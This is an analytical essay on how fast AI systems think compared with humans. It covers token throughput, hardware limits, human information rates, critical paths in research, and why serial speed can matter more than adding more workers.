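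Better software is also hard to classify. Chalmers suggests distinguishing speed improvements from algorithmic ones and stipulating which of them count as gains in intelligence. But Hutter points out that some algorithmic improvements only compute the same answers more efficiently. For example, someone who knows the secret primes behind Rivest's puzzle can skip trillions of squarings and get the same number, so the new method is also a gain in speed. It makes more sense to ask whether a change lets a machine find answers it couldn't have found before even with proportionately more time, or only lets it find the same answers sooner.

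A deadline makes even that distinction less useful, because a late answer may be worthless. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested this with simulated laboratory decisions. AI models had to accept or reject a sample, and any late answer counted as a rejection. Accepting a good sample earned about one point, accepting a bad one lost about one, and rejecting was worth roughly zero.

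With no time limit, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before answering, earned an average of 0.454 points more than always rejecting. A perfect decision-maker would have earned 0.476 more. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, Opus earned only 0.047 more because most of its answers were late. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, which answered without reasoning, earned 0.284 more at the same deadline. Opus with accelerated output, a faster service at twice the price per token, did best at deadlines of four seconds and above. Its lead over standard Opus, which came mainly from speed, was large at four seconds and very small at ten.

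Measuring quality and speed separately and multiplying them can give a misleading estimate of an AI's usefulness. In another of the paper's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 reasoned about 1,200 decisions with the same 2.1-second deadline. Multiplying the share of answers that arrived on time by the average value of an answer predicted about twice the benefit that Haiku delivered. Its late answers were worth about five times as much as its on-time ones, so the deadline removed most of the value. The decisions were artificial, and a simple calculation could have made them perfectly, but the same error can arise whenever the most useful answers take the longest.

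The value of speed also depends on the task. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had different sizes of the same family of language models play the fighting game Street Fighter. At the same numerical precision, a model with 3 billion parameters beat one with 7 billion because the smaller model took 222 milliseconds to act and the larger took 394. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was even faster but did worse than both because its decisions were too poor. Each move in the game takes about 200 milliseconds, so thinking faster than that has no benefit.

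In a simulation of stock trading, a model with 14 billion parameters made a 23% profit in a day, while one with 7 billion, about twice as fast, lost 13%. The smaller model's speed clearly didn't make up for misreading the market. But the simulation used only two stocks on a single day, so the figures are weak evidence about real profits.

### Same answers, different speeds

Hutter asks whether a program that answers in a second is more intelligent than one that always gives the same answers but takes a week.

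Speed does not count as intelligence on the measure that Legg and Hutter proposed. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that the formula deliberately leaves out time, so two agents that choose the same actions get the same score even if one would never finish choosing. There is a good case for leaving it out, since a mathematician who takes a year to find a proof understands it as well as one who finds it in a day. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly says that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own words. The entry also reports the philosopher Tim Maudlin's view that even extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking.

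Dennett (1987) gives the opposite answer in *Fast Thinking*. He imagines one program running on two machines, one of them a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can control a body in the real world. Dennett argues that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to respond can't look after itself. He thinks the speed a mind needs depends on how fast the events that matter to it happen. In a universe where those events happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

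Schaul and colleagues agree that a practical test of intelligence has to include time, but show that this is easy to do badly. If a test counts wins per second, a program that plays 1,000 random games a second and wins one of them scores higher than a careful program that plays one game a second and wins 90% of the time. They propose instead giving every agent the same total time and scoring its average result. They also prefer environments that carry on while an agent is still deciding.

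Much of the disagreement comes from what "the same answers" means. The Legg–Hutter formula assumes that agent and environment take turns, so nothing changes while the agent is thinking. In Dennett's example, the car hits the beer-can machine before it has decided to step out of the road, and from then on the two machines face different situations and do different things. For work that can wait, such as a proof, the first answer seems right, and speed affects only when the result arrives. When the situation changes in the meantime, Dennett is right that speed is part of competence. Whether to call that competence "intelligence" is then a choice of words, but Chalmers's choice has the advantage of keeping the two feedback loops separate.

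Chalmers thinks that extra speed and numbers could have almost the same effect as greater intelligence. In his 2012 reply, he imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of brilliant scientists achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. He says this being would be as far above us as we are above dogs, if not mice. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a team of emulated scientists of the same size would have to work about 158 million times as fast as the originals to match it. Chalmers stipulates that none of the scientists in that team would be any more intelligent than before.

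## How fast do AI systems think today, compared with people?

Chalmers's imagined team of scientists would have to think roughly 158 million times as fast as people. A common comparison between brains and computer chips makes such speeds look almost achievable. A neuron sends at most a few hundred signals a second, while a modern chip runs about a billion clock cycles. If a busy neuron sends 100 signals a second, the chip is ten million times as fast.

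The AI researcher Ege Erdil argued in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) that this ratio is a very poor guide to how fast an AI system thinks. A commenter could not recall anyone claiming that current AI systems think many orders of magnitude faster than people, and Erdil replied that Yudkowsky had used the clock-speed comparison in a 2010 debate with Hanson.

### From clock cycles to tokens

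A chip can do hardly any useful work in one cycle of the clock that keeps its circuits in step. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, takes about 30 cycles to read from its nearest cache (a small store of fast memory) and 200 to 350 to read from the next one. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies grids of numbers together. Erdil found that any matrix multiplication takes the A100 at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. One large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.

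A language model has to do many of these multiplications in order, because each layer needs the result of the layer before. Erdil assumed about 100 layers with two multiplications in each:

100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds per token

That is 50 tokens per second. Each token takes about 28 million clock cycles, so a chip whose clock ticks ten million times as often as a neuron fires produces tokens at only half the neuron's firing rate.

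The estimate dates from January 2024 and partly rests on the commercial assumption that operators want large multiplications because they keep an expensive chip busy. If each multiplication took the A100's minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the same calculation would give 0.9 milliseconds per token, or about 1,100 tokens per second, though the chip's memory would probably keep the speed below that.

Erdil also made the stronger claim that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. A leading language model needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per token, so a computer as powerful as a brain could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He therefore preferred to compare total computation.

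This part of the argument is weaker. As a commenter pointed out, 10^15 is an estimate of the computation needed to imitate the brain's inner workings, and some other method might get the same results with far less. Total computation is also a better measure of parallel capacity than of serial speed.

### Could better hardware close the gap?

Several commenters thought Erdil had understated the chip's speed relative to the neuron's, because a single firing of a neuron is no more a thought than a clock cycle is. One of them assumed that a person takes 300 milliseconds to react to an event, and that 187 of those milliseconds are left for the brain after signals travel along the nerves. At a thousand steps per second, the brain has time for 187 steps in a row. Erdil's language model does 200 multiplications in a row in 20 milliseconds. On these very rough figures, the model does a similar number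 of steps about nine times as fast.

The same commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, argued that dedicated hardware could be much faster. An ordinary AI chip reuses the same circuits for different parts of a model. A dedicated machine would have a separate circuit for each of the model's parameters, as the brain has a separate synapse for each connection. The engineer calculated that a machine for a model with 175 billion parameters would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100, and might run one to two million times as fast as a brain.

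Erdil replied that light is too slow to keep a machine that large synchronized. With 10^15 circuits, the chip would cover about two square kilometres, and its clock could run at no more than about 300,000 cycles a second. That would still be 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain. The engineer answered that designers would split the machine into thousands of chips joined by optical links. Erdil pointed out that signals would still have to travel between the chips and that the model's layers would still run one after another. The engineer conceded that nobody was likely to build the machine, because the same silicon and electricity would earn more in slower systems that many users share.

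Another commenter based an argument on heat. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about a hundredth of a watt, so a chip can work at roughly 100,000 times the power density. That leaves plenty of room for faster machines. But power density limits how much total work can happen in a given space, and much of that work may be parallel.

Companies have since tried a modest form of dedicated hardware. The start-up Taalas makes a chip that runs a single small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 8B. AI := Driven's *AI Model Comparison* (2026) lists the chip at 17,000 tokens per second, which is 340 times Erdil's estimate. The engineer was right that dedicated circuits can be far faster, but a model this small can't do most of what people want from a leading model.

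### Memory and batching

The usual limit on output speed is how quickly a chip can read from its memory. To produce a token, the chip needs the model's active weights, the parameters that take part in that particular pass. Some models use all their weights for every token. Others, known as mixture-of-experts models, are divided into many parts and use only a few of them at a time. Either way, the weights usually don't fit in the small, fast memory next to the chip's circuits, so the chip has to fetch them from larger memory again for the next token. This gives a simple lower limit:

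time per pass ≥ size of the active weights / memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory per second. Suppose a model has 50 billion active weights that take up one byte each, or 50 gigabytes, and the chip can read 5,000 gigabytes per second. Reading the weights for each pass takes at least 50/5,000 of a second, or 10 milliseconds, so the model can't produce more than 100 tokens per second at one token per pass. A faster clock wouldn't help, because the arithmetic circuits already spend most of their time waiting for data.

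Operators can get more than one token from each pass of a large model by having a small model guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. This technique, called speculative decoding, works well on predictable text but gains little otherwise.

Reading 50 gigabytes to produce a single token is wasteful, so operators process many users' replies in the same pass, which is called batching. The chip still has to read each user's stored context, which consists of intermediate results kept from that conversation. If each context takes up half a gigabyte, each extra user adds a tenth of a millisecond to the pass.

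| Users in the batch | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 ms | 99 | 99 |
| 20 | 12 ms | 83 | 1,667 |
| 100 | 20 ms | 50 | 5,000 |
| 300 | 40 ms | 25 | 7,500 |

Cutting the batch from 100 users to one would double that user's speed but reduce the chip's total output by 98%. Engineers call each user's speed "interactivity" and the chip's total output "throughput", as SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explain. The example leaves out the time for arithmetic, which eventually becomes the limit as the batch grows. It also assumes that every user needs the same weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens often need different parts of the model, so the chip has to read more of it for a large batch.

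The operator can also spread the weights over several chips. With ten chips, each would read 5 gigabytes in one millisecond, which would allow 1,000 tokens per second. But the chips have to exchange results as each token passes through the layers. 200 exchanges of 5 microseconds each would add another millisecond and halve the speed to 500 tokens per second. Ten chips would then be about five times as fast as one.

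This is why speed costs so much. Willison (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was charging six times the normal price for a faster version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model.

### Output speeds in 2026

The standard versions of leading models still run at roughly the speed Erdil estimated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, produces 45 to 49 tokens per second, according to *GPT-6 Astra* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and Artificial Analysis measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 69. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, a mid-tier model, is much faster, at 204 tokens per second according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*.

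Small differences between these figures don't mean much. Artificial Analysis divides the number of tokens by the total time for the request, including the wait before the first token, according to its *Comparison of Models*. An earlier Korean edition of its GPT-6 Astra page listed 71 tokens per second, probably because that figure left out the wait.

Special hardware can make a large model much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service running GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI describes this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Only a small group of customers could use the service at launch.

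The service runs on chips from Cerebras, which makes each chip from a whole wafer of silicon instead of cutting the wafer into many small chips. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that each wafer has 44 gigabytes of fast memory on the chip itself. The model's weights stay in that memory, spread over as many wafers as needed, and only the results of each layer move to the next layer.

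Cerebras's newest system, the CS-4, doubles the bandwidth of each wafer to 43.2 million gigabytes per second. Cerebras (2026) says the system produces more than 4,400 tokens per second for each user on GPT-OSS-120B, a model anyone can download from OpenAI, though speeds vary with the model and the length of the text.

If all of that bandwidth could serve one token at once, a wafer could read its entire memory in about a microsecond. At 4,400 tokens per second, each token takes about 227 microseconds, presumably in part because the layers have to run in order, which leaves most of the wafer idle or serving other users while any one token passes through.

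GPT-OSS-120B is also far behind the leading models. It scores 4 on the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Google*, a comparison of the models that Google offers, while Gemini 4 Neon scores 61. Among the models with published speeds, the very fast ones are less capable. The main exception is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast.

### Words per minute

The simplest way to compare these speeds with a person's is to count words. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) give 120 words per minute for an advanced typist and 160 for speech that listeners can follow comfortably.

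| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of typing speed | Multiple of speaking speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about 47 | 2,100 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 | 3,100 | 26 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 204 | 9,200 | 77 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 280 | 210 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on a CS-4 | over 4,400 | 198,000 | 1,650 | 1,240 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas's chip | 17,000 | 765,000 | 6,400 | 4,800 |

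Zheng and Meister's typist is copying a handwritten manuscript. Someone who has to work out what to write is much slower, so the table understates how much faster a model drafts a report. A commenter on Erdil's post calculated that 50 tokens per second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times what an average programmer writes, but added that the models of early 2024 could produce little except routine code at that speed.

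Reading gives a different ratio, because a model processes its input text in parallel. Zheng and Meister's figures for reading English work out at roughly 340 to 540 words per minute, so a person would need 23 to 37 hours to read a million tokens, the most that many leading models can accept at once. A model that took five minutes to read them would be 280 to 450 times as fast.

The ratio also depends on the length of the text. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured how long four models take to produce their first token without reasoning first. For two GPT-5.6 models, each extra stretch of text added more delay than the last. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, the delay grew roughly in proportion to the length, as a person's reading time does.

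### Bits per second

Zheng and Meister measure speed in information rather than words, because words don't work as a measure for chess or solving a puzzle. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. To find a person's information rate, they estimate how many different actions the person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys.

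English is predictable enough that readers can often guess the next letter, so each letter carries only about one bit of information. At 120 words per minute and five letters per word, the typist produces ten letters a second, or 10 bits per second. The same calculation for speech at the recommended rate gives 13 bits per second.

Slow fingers and tongues don't seem to explain these numbers. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. A scrambled cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder memorised the cube in 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits per second with almost no movement. The record holder for memorising random binary digits learned 1,467 of them in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. Zheng and Meister conclude that people think and act at about 10 bits per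 second, though their senses take in about a billion bits per second.

By the same method, a token carries a little under 4 bits, so GPT-6 Astra writes at about 176 bits per second, or 18 times the human rate. This is the same as its advantage over the typist because the human rate of 10 bits per second was calculated from typing.

The size of the AI's advantage depends on which human task it is compared with. Zheng and Meister list human rates from about 5 bits per second for pressing the right button in a laboratory test to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. GPT-6 Astra is 35 times as fast as the lowest of these rates and less than four times as fast as the highest. The list includes two different rates for speech, 39 bits per second in a study of 17 languages and 13 for listening to English.

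These figures don't support the more dramatic claims about AI speed. ZME Science reported that AI models process information at kilobits to megabits per second, "millions of times faster" than people. But even a megabit per second is only 100,000 times the human rate of 10 bits per second. By Zheng and Meister's method, GPT-6 Astra writes at less than 200 bits per second and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast at about 2,800.

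It is also unclear whether 10 bits per second is the speed of human thought. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, but told Zimmer (2024) that the total would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the measure counts only choices that change the outcome. Someone turning a Rubik's cube makes a few such choices a second, and the measure leaves out the many fine movements that the hands and nervous system handle. Jiang also thinks people may have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never shows in their behaviour, but considers its size an open question.

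The larger problem with using bits to measure k is that they count the results of thinking rather than the amount of thinking. A mathematician who spends a year deciding whether a conjecture is true, and then answers "yes", has done a lot of thinking but produced only one bit.

### Time to finish the same task

It is more direct to time a person and a machine on the same job, as the definition of k requires. In Kang and colleagues' Street Fighter tests, a 3-billion-parameter model took 222 milliseconds and a 7-billion-parameter model took 394. If a person reacts in about 300 milliseconds, the smaller model is slightly faster than the person, with a k of about 1.4, and the larger one is slower, with a k of about 0.8.

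Memorising binary digits is easier for a language model, which has the list in its input and only has to copy it out. Even if each of the 1,467 digits were a separate token, GPT-6 Astra would need about half a minute. Most people could not do the task at any speed. The record holder took five minutes to learn the digits and had up to 15 more to write them down, so k is somewhere between 10 and 40 against the best person in the world.

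A machine can also be superhuman and slow. Erdil gave the example of chess programs in 1997, which, on an ordinary computer, could match the best players only with vastly more time per move. They are a counterexample to some commenters' suggestion that whenever AI can do a task at all, it does it much faster than people, though the slow period in chess didn't last long.

For office work, coding and science, Artificial Analysis estimates how long each model spends on a typical task in its Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra takes 3.1 minutes on its lowest effort setting and 19.2 on its highest. Gemini 4 Carbon takes 32.8 minutes on its high setting. The value of k then depends on how long a person would need:

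| Machine's time | Person needs 30 minutes | Person needs 2 hours | Person needs 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 minutes | 10 | 39 | 155 |
| 19.2 minutes | 1.6 | 6 | 25 |
| 32.8 minutes | 0.9 | 4 | 15 |

These values apply only to tasks that the machine gets right. They also slightly overstate the machine's speed, because Artificial Analysis divides the number of tokens by the output speed, which leaves out the time that programs and websites take to respond.

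### Why tokens per second is a poor measure

GPT-6 Astra's output speed is nearly the same at every effort setting, but the model takes six times as long to finish a task on the highest setting as on the lowest. Most of the extra time goes into written reasoning that the user usually doesn't see in full. On the highest setting, the model works for about 200 seconds before it starts its answer, long enough to write roughly 9,000 tokens. If the answer is 500 tokens long, the user receives about 375 words in 211 seconds, or 107 words per minute, which is slower than Zheng and Meister's typist.

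The extra reasoning raises the model's score from 43 to 57, but it also makes the number of tokens a poor guide to how much thinking has taken place. One model may need 2,000 tokens to reach a conclusion that takes another model 20,000, and if both produce tokens at the same speed, the first will finish in a tenth of the time. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* defines a "time to first answer token", which includes any reasoning time, so that users can compare models that reason with models that don't. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so the amount of text in a token varies between models.

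A model can finish a job faster without producing tokens any faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These times come from simulations. Astra's standard output speed seems to be no higher than Sol's, so the gain must come mostly from using fewer or quicker steps.

A model spends much of a computer-use task waiting. It clicks a button, waits for the page to load, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Faster output shortens only the last step, which is partly why Er measured a 5.6-fold gain from Ultrafast on a set of office tasks, well short of 14-fold.

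Mistakes also add time. Suppose a job takes a person four hours and a model ten minutes, so k appears to be 24. If the model succeeds 70% of the time and someone needs 20 minutes to check each attempt, the expected time to a correct result is (10 + 20)/0.7, or about 43 minutes. The effective speed-up is between five and six. This assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. If the model keeps making the same mistake, it never finishes the job and k is undefined.

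Erdil made a similar point in reply to his critics. GPT-4 produced tokens more slowly than the older GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on hard tasks because it made more progress with each token. By then he had also accepted that AI systems could think faster than people. He estimated that a model producing 50 tokens per second writes about 20 times as fast as a person types. He objected mainly to turning that into a factor of ten million.

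### A defensible range for k

For substantial writing or programming work that a leading model can do to a professional standard, a reasonable estimate of k at the end of 2026 is about 10 to 100. This range fits the times in the table for jobs that take a person most of a day. It also matches the view of the commenters on Erdil's post who put language models at 10 to 100 times faster than people at tasks both can do.

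k is often below 10 for short jobs, and also when the model spends most of its time operating slow software or a person has to check everything it does. A large model may be slower than a person in tasks that depend on quick reactions. On the fastest hardware, k could reach a few hundred for long stretches of reasoning that need nothing from the outside world. Values in the thousands are realistic only for reading or for small models doing simple work.

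## What can extra time do that extra workers cannot?

A mind running at 100 times normal human speed (k = 100) does as much thinking in a year as a hundred people, but it can use the results of its first subjective decade in its second. The hundred people work in parallel, so they all start from what was known at the beginning of the year.

Order matters for skills as well as discoveries. A physics student needs calculus before mechanics and mechanics before quantum theory, so a hundred students can't complete a four-year degree in two weeks by learning one per cent of it each. Order also matters in plans, because the best second step often depends on how the first one went.

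Today's language models probably build up less knowledge than a person would in the same subjective time. Their parameters normally stay fixed while they work, so what a model figures out survives only as text it can reread. A model producing 50 tokens per second would reach a one-million-token input limit in about five and a half hours. After that it would have to rely on notes or summaries, and if these were poor, it would waste some of its extra time rediscovering things.

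### The longest chain in a project

Suppose a project takes 400 years of work at human speed, and 40 of those years consist of steps that must happen in sequence. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path. If the work is all thinking, the project takes at least as long as the larger of these two numbers:

total work / (number of workers × k)

critical path / k

| Who does the work | Total work divided among them | Critical path | Shortest possible time |
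|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 400 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| 10 people | 40 years | 40 years | 40 years |
| 100 people | 4 years | 40 years | 40 years |
| 1 mind at k = 100 | 4 years | 0.4 years | 4 years |
| 10 minds at k = 100 | 0.4 years | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |

Ten people can finish in 40 years if one of them works through the chain of steps that must be done in order while the other nine do everything else. Hiring 90 more people wouldn't shorten this. One mind that thinks 100 times as fast as a person (k = 100) does as much thinking per year as those hundred people, but it finishes in four years. Ten such minds finish in less than five months.

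These are best cases because they assume that the other work fits neatly around the chain and that nobody loses time explaining things to colleagues. They also leave out experiments and other steps that a faster thinker doesn't speed up.

A large team can get ahead of the chain only by guessing the results of unfinished steps. If a step has ten plausible results, ten teams can each assume a different one and start on the next step early. Covering two steps ahead takes a hundred teams, and covering six takes a million. Liu and colleagues point out the same tradeoff in simulated decision problems. A computer can guess a whole sequence of events and check every step at once, but the number of guesses it needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Extra workers can therefore save a little time, but the number needed soon becomes impractical.

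### Yudkowsky's argument from history

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) attributes most of the difference between the eleventh and twenty-first centuries to time, meaning the ability of events to happen one after another. He calls this resource "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and the inventors of the transistor needed someone else to have discovered electricity first.

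The example is a good illustration, but it doesn't show how much sequential thinking the thousand years of progress required. The world also gained billions of people in that time, many of whom did useful work in parallel, and the chain of discoveries didn't advance every day. Yudkowsky similarly guesses that the thoughts that changed his views on speed over the sixteen years to 2013 would take only about twenty days if he had them in sequence. A fast thinker might therefore repeat a thousand years of progress in much less than a thousand subjective years, though it wouldn't know in advance which thoughts would matter.

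Neurons can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second, such as recognising a face, must take at most about a hundred steps in a row. This is the "hundred-step rule", which Yudkowsky takes from a 1982 paper by Feldman and Ballard. Billions of neurons may be active at each step, but a brain can't complete a million steps in that second if each depends on the one before.

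Computers can carry out far more steps in a row. If people had talked without a break for the past 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the longest conversation would contain about 10^12 remarks. An ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out about 10^14 operations in a row in a day. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, a multiplication is much simpler than a remark. Tokens are a fairer comparison. At 50 tokens per second, a language model adds about 4.3 million a day to a chain of reasoning, which is still far more than anyone could say in that time.

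Yudkowsky uses chip making as evidence that industry values depth. Intel spent only about 17% of its sales on research and development and could, with difficulty, have doubled its research staff to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast, but it had not done so. He concludes that Intel expected its largest gains from discoveries that build on current ones, which extra staff can't reach early.

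Intel's behaviour has other possible explanations. Doubling the research budget would have been very expensive even if it had halved the schedule, and customers might not have bought new chips twice as often. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made outside the company. The example shows that Intel didn't think a faster schedule was worth the money, but it doesn't show that a faster schedule was impossible.

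Yudkowsky thinks that in science as a whole, the number of researchers has grown much more than the pace of progress, as Hanson described in computer hardware. He doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, but admits that this is an impression from a distant view of most fields.

If he is right about the pattern, its cause matters a great deal for AI. Discoveries may have to build on each other, in which case extra machine researchers would help as little as extra human ones, and only speed would do much good. Or problems may get harder at about the rate that fields add people. Yudkowsky thinks the most plausible explanations are failings of human institutions, such as older scientists who never accept new ideas and funders who can't tell which researchers are productive. A population of AI copies might avoid these failings, so it could gain much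 more from adding researchers than human science has.

### How much do extra researchers add?

Economists have a standard way to describe the returns to research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

- A is the level of technology, such as the productivity of an economy or the efficiency of a program.
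- I is the amount of research effort at a given time, often the number of researchers.
- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.
- λ measures how well research effort adds up. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much at any moment. Below 1, they produce less than twice as much because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.
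- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce only 10 times as much (100^0.5). If everything involved in research, including the experiments, ran a hundred times as fast instead, output per calendar year would rise a hundredfold whatever the value of λ. The researchers would have the same ideas in the same order, only sooner. In general, N times as many researchers working k times as fast produce k × N^λ times as much.

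The critical-path example shows why λ is unlikely to be constant. Going from one person to ten makes that project ten times as fast (λ = 1), but going from ten to a hundred makes it no faster (λ = 0). A single estimate of λ for a whole field averages over many projects and may not apply to a workforce much larger than the field has ever had.

Estimates of λ vary widely. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) found an average of about 0.2 across many earlier studies. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older estimates between 0.1 and 0.85.

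| Estimate | λ | Effect of 100 times as much research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the older estimates | 0.1 | 1.6 times the output |
| Sequeira and Neves's average | about 0.2 | 2.5 times |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.39 | 6 times |
| Highest of the older estimates | 0.85 | 50 times |
| US productivity, 1948 to 2014 | 1.33 | 460 times |

The last figure is close to useless. Erdil and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.82, so one standard error either way covers effects from about 10 times the output to 20,000 times. They can't even rule out λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect. The estimate is this imprecise because researchers and productivity both grew fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. That makes it very hard to tell whether there were strong returns to extra researchers and rapidly worsening prospects, or weak returns and prospects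 that worsened more slowly. For separating λ from β, the 67 years of data provide about as much information as three independent observations.

The Stockfish estimate is much more precise, with a standard error of 0.08. But it measures research effort by the number of tests the project's computers completed each day, so it reflects the effect of extra testing rather than extra people. Erdil and colleagues also estimated λ for four other kinds of software, including computer vision. Their central estimates were between 1.3 and 2.1, but each rests on a single figure for long-run progress, and the true value for each could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.4 to above 5.

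A value above 1 is conceivable, since Solomonoff expected a research community's output to grow faster than its size if its members communicated well. Still, Sequeira and Neves's average comes from far more studies than any other figure here, and it implies that extra workers are a very poor substitute for speed. They found some signs of publication bias, and estimates tend to be higher when studies measure research effort by labour, so the right value for headcount may be above 0.2.

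None of these estimates comes from copying a researcher. When a field expands, the newcomers may be less able than the people already there, and each needs years of training. A company could make a thousand trained copies of its best AI researcher in an afternoon, which should raise λ. But the copies may keep having the same ideas as each other.

### Fifty thousand players against one

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team called the World. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team and a fifth master advised it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into anything in his life.

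Yudkowsky used the game as evidence that human minds combine badly. By his count, the voters on a typical move had about 10^18 synapses between them and Kasparov had 10^14, but Kasparov still won. The World's players could share ideas only in words, whereas an AI system might analyse a position carefully and then copy its understanding to a hundred others. Numbers clearly did help, since the team played far better than its strongest members could have alone.

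In a later correction, Yudkowsky noted that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World team's forum during the game. Yudkowsky accepted that this substantially weakened the evidence, since Kasparov could use the thinking of thousands of other people as well as his own, while they couldn't see his analysis.

Even without the forum, the game would be weak evidence about speed. Kasparov won because he was a much better player than nearly everyone who voted, not because he had more time. A fairer test would give one player a hundred days for each move and a hundred equally strong players one day each.

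In *New report*, an online discussion of his paper, Yudkowsky guessed that a team's output grows nearly in proportion to its size up to five people, and that returns become very poor as groups grow to hundreds or thousands. A commenter explained part of the reason. A new member of a 5,000-person chess team will spend most of the time on moves that others have already examined, instead of exploring moves that nobody has considered.

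### Longer reasoning or more attempts

Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because an experimenter can use the same number of tokens on one long chain of reasoning or on many short ones. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to do each. In the sequential method, software stops the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait", which encourages it to reconsider what it has written. In the parallel method, the model answers the same question up to 64 times, and the software picks the most common answer.

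Longer chains of reasoning usually do better on hard questions with definite answers. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Aggarwal and Welleck in which longer reasoning beat majority voting at the same number of tokens on four sets of mathematics problems, some from olympiads. They also cite a test on graduate-level science questions in which voting stopped helping after a while, but longer reasoning kept improving the results until the model ran out of room for more text.

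The broadest comparison is *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025), which tested five openly available models on three difficult reasoning benchmarks. Attempts that built on earlier ones beat independent attempts in 95.6% of the configurations tested, and raised accuracy by up to 46.7%.

Independent attempts at a problem cannot build on one another. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that once a model has solved the problems it finds easy, solving each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of at least one correct answer. Majority voting would almost certainly reject that answer, so the operator also needs another way to recognise it. In a longer chain of reasoning, the model can use a partial result or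 detect a mistake, which may make a nearly hopeless problem manageable.

The extra accuracy of a single long chain takes time. Suppose a model produces 50 tokens per second and has a budget of 20,000 tokens. Ten attempts of 2,000 tokens each take 40 seconds if they run at once, but a single chain of 20,000 tokens takes 400 seconds. On hardware ten times as fast, the long chain also takes 40 seconds. For a user with a deadline, the main benefit of serial speed is that the more accurate method becomes quick enough to use.

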